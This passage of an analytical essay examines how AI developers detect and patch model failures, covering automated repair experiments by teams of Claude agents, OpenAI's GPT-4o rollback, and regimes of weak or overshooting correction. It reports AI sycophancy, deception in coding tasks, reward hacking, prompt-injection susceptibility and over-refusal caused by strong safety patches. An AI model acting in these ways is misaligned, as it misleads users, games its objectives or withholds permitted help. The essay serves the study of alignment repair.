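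Two models are too few to identify a regime. The remaining 17% could be a steady rate under continuing pressure, or a rate that is still falling toward zero. Testing later models could show which, if OpenAI kept the tasks unchanged. But developers have a good reason to change a test once models do well on it, because it no longer distinguishes one model from the next.

### Repairs in hours

Automated research could make repair much faster. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that fine-tunes models, with little human help, to reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training). Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a larger experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one failure at a time to fix in a small open model. The ten failures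 included sycophancy, deception and reward hacking.

Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score, then tried again for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{original score}}$$

which is the correction gain if the best possible score is the intended level. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. For sycophancy, the best method reached 26%. For deception, Anthropic gives 85%, compared with 20% for the best human idea.

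Across the seven failures for which people had proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair contest, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't test and revise it. They also caution that picking the best of about 150 noisy results overstates the winner's performance. Even so, repair in hours is much faster than the 101 days between GPT-4o's rollback and GPT-5, although OpenAI was building an entire new model in that time.

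Fast repair does not shorten discovery delay, because the agents need a benchmark. Someone must already have noticed the failure and worked out how to measure it. Chen and colleagues list rare and unknown failures among the main limits of the approach, along with problems that appear only when an agent works for days.

The agents' choice of what to optimize also matters a great deal. When a team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark (a test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. A developer who watched only the first benchmark would have recorded a strong correction when the wider problem had hardly changed.

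Side effects were common too. Accuracy at following precise instructions fell in all ten of the reported fixes, in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The fix for reward hacking also lowered accuracy on grade-school maths by 10 points. Each fall in instruction-following was within its margin of error, but ten falls out of ten would be unlikely if the fixes did no harm, although the tests shared the same prompts and so are not independent. The check for lost ability could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If developers applied one fix after another and compared each new model only with the previous one, several losses of the size seen here could accumulate undetected.

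The clearest evidence on strong patches comes from two week-long runs on larger models, in which the agents worked on ten safety problems together. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. This check accounted for 69 of 73 rejections on a model with 32 billion parameters and contributed to 84 of 90 on one with 72 billion. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100 on a combined scale, and the best rejected one scored 48.0.

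| Share of gap closed, 32-billion-parameter model | Best accepted method | Best rejected method |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy or delusion | 17% | 65% |
| Self-harm | 13% | 58% |
| Harmful uplift | 9% | 43% |
| Deception | 23% | 49% |

The agents found much stronger corrections, which came with over-refusal. There was no delay, since the agents saw the result of each attempt before making the next. The rejected model's over-refusal was still mild on average, at 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10 where 1 is best, so some developers might have accepted it. Chen and colleagues also think a method could exist that achieves the same safety without the over-refusal.

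There was less evidence that reducing one of the ten problems made others worse. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of 340 methods improved all ten, although 135 made harmful uplift (help with dangerous activities) worse. This is mildly encouraging about bias substitution, at least for the problems Chen and colleagues measured.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. If this result holds in production, the repair delay for well-understood failures could shrink to a few days. Developers would then be tempted to patch more often, and each patch would have its own side effects.

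### The case for each regime

Occasional replacement best fits how OpenAI handles serious faults. It restored an older version of GPT-4o within days, and the large fall in measured sycophancy came with a new model months later. In June 2025, it also withdrew a version of o4-mini within a week. That version was meant to improve answer length, but automatic monitoring detected more content flags, a side effect that measuring length would not have revealed.

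Smaller changes don't fit this pattern. OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's default tone four times in 53 days, between 22 January and 16 March 2026. It seems to have a quick, gentle correction and a slow, strong one. A system prompt takes hours to change, but OpenAI notes that it affects behaviour less than further training does. Using both is sensible if whoever plans the slow correction accounts for what the quick one has already done. If complaints about January's model shape the training of a model released in May, the February and March adjustments may already have dealt with them.

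The argument for weak correction is that some of the bad behavior remains after a patch, as with GPT-5's 17% deception rate in coding, though a single comparison is not enough to show that the remaining rate is steady. Anthropic's backlog of flawed training environments in early 2026 is also consistent with weak correction.

The best evidence that current practice resembles strong correction with overshoot comes from refusals and tone. GPT-5.2's excessive caution and GPT-5.3's lower safety scores are at least consistent with a correction in each direction. The evidence that delay caused them is much weaker. A badly chosen target or an unavoidable side effect would explain both, and Chen and colleagues' results show that strong patches can cause over-refusal even when feedback is immediate.

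### The missing figures

To estimate a correction gain, outsiders would need to know how a model behaved before and after a patch, with the rest of its training unchanged, and what level of that behaviour its developers were aiming for. Neither of OpenAI's posts on GPT-4o gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn update, so even the effect of that rollback is unknown. Similarly, the GPT-5.3 announcement and card don't give refusal rates.

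Delay is even harder to estimate, because the posts date the release, the discovery and the rollback to within a day but don't identify the training step at which sycophancy began to rise. OpenAI's release notes contain one complete interval for a different kind of fault. On 10 January 2026, while shortening GPT-5.2's thinking time on some settings, OpenAI accidentally shortened it on the "Extended" setting too, and it corrected the mistake 25 days later, on 4 February. An unintended change in sycophancy could plausibly last longer, because OpenAI has no number for sycophancy that it can set as it does thinking time.

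The closest thing to a published gain comes from OpenAI's update to GPT-5 on 3 October 2025. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on conversations with distressed users, and reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. If the target is zero, that is a gain of 0.65 to 0.8 for one update. Under the patching equation, a gain in this range reduces the problem smoothly if $d = 0$, produces swings that die out if $d = 1$, and produces swings that grow if $d = 2$. The update replaced a version from 15 August, 49 days earlier, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell which case applies without knowing the number of training rounds in between.
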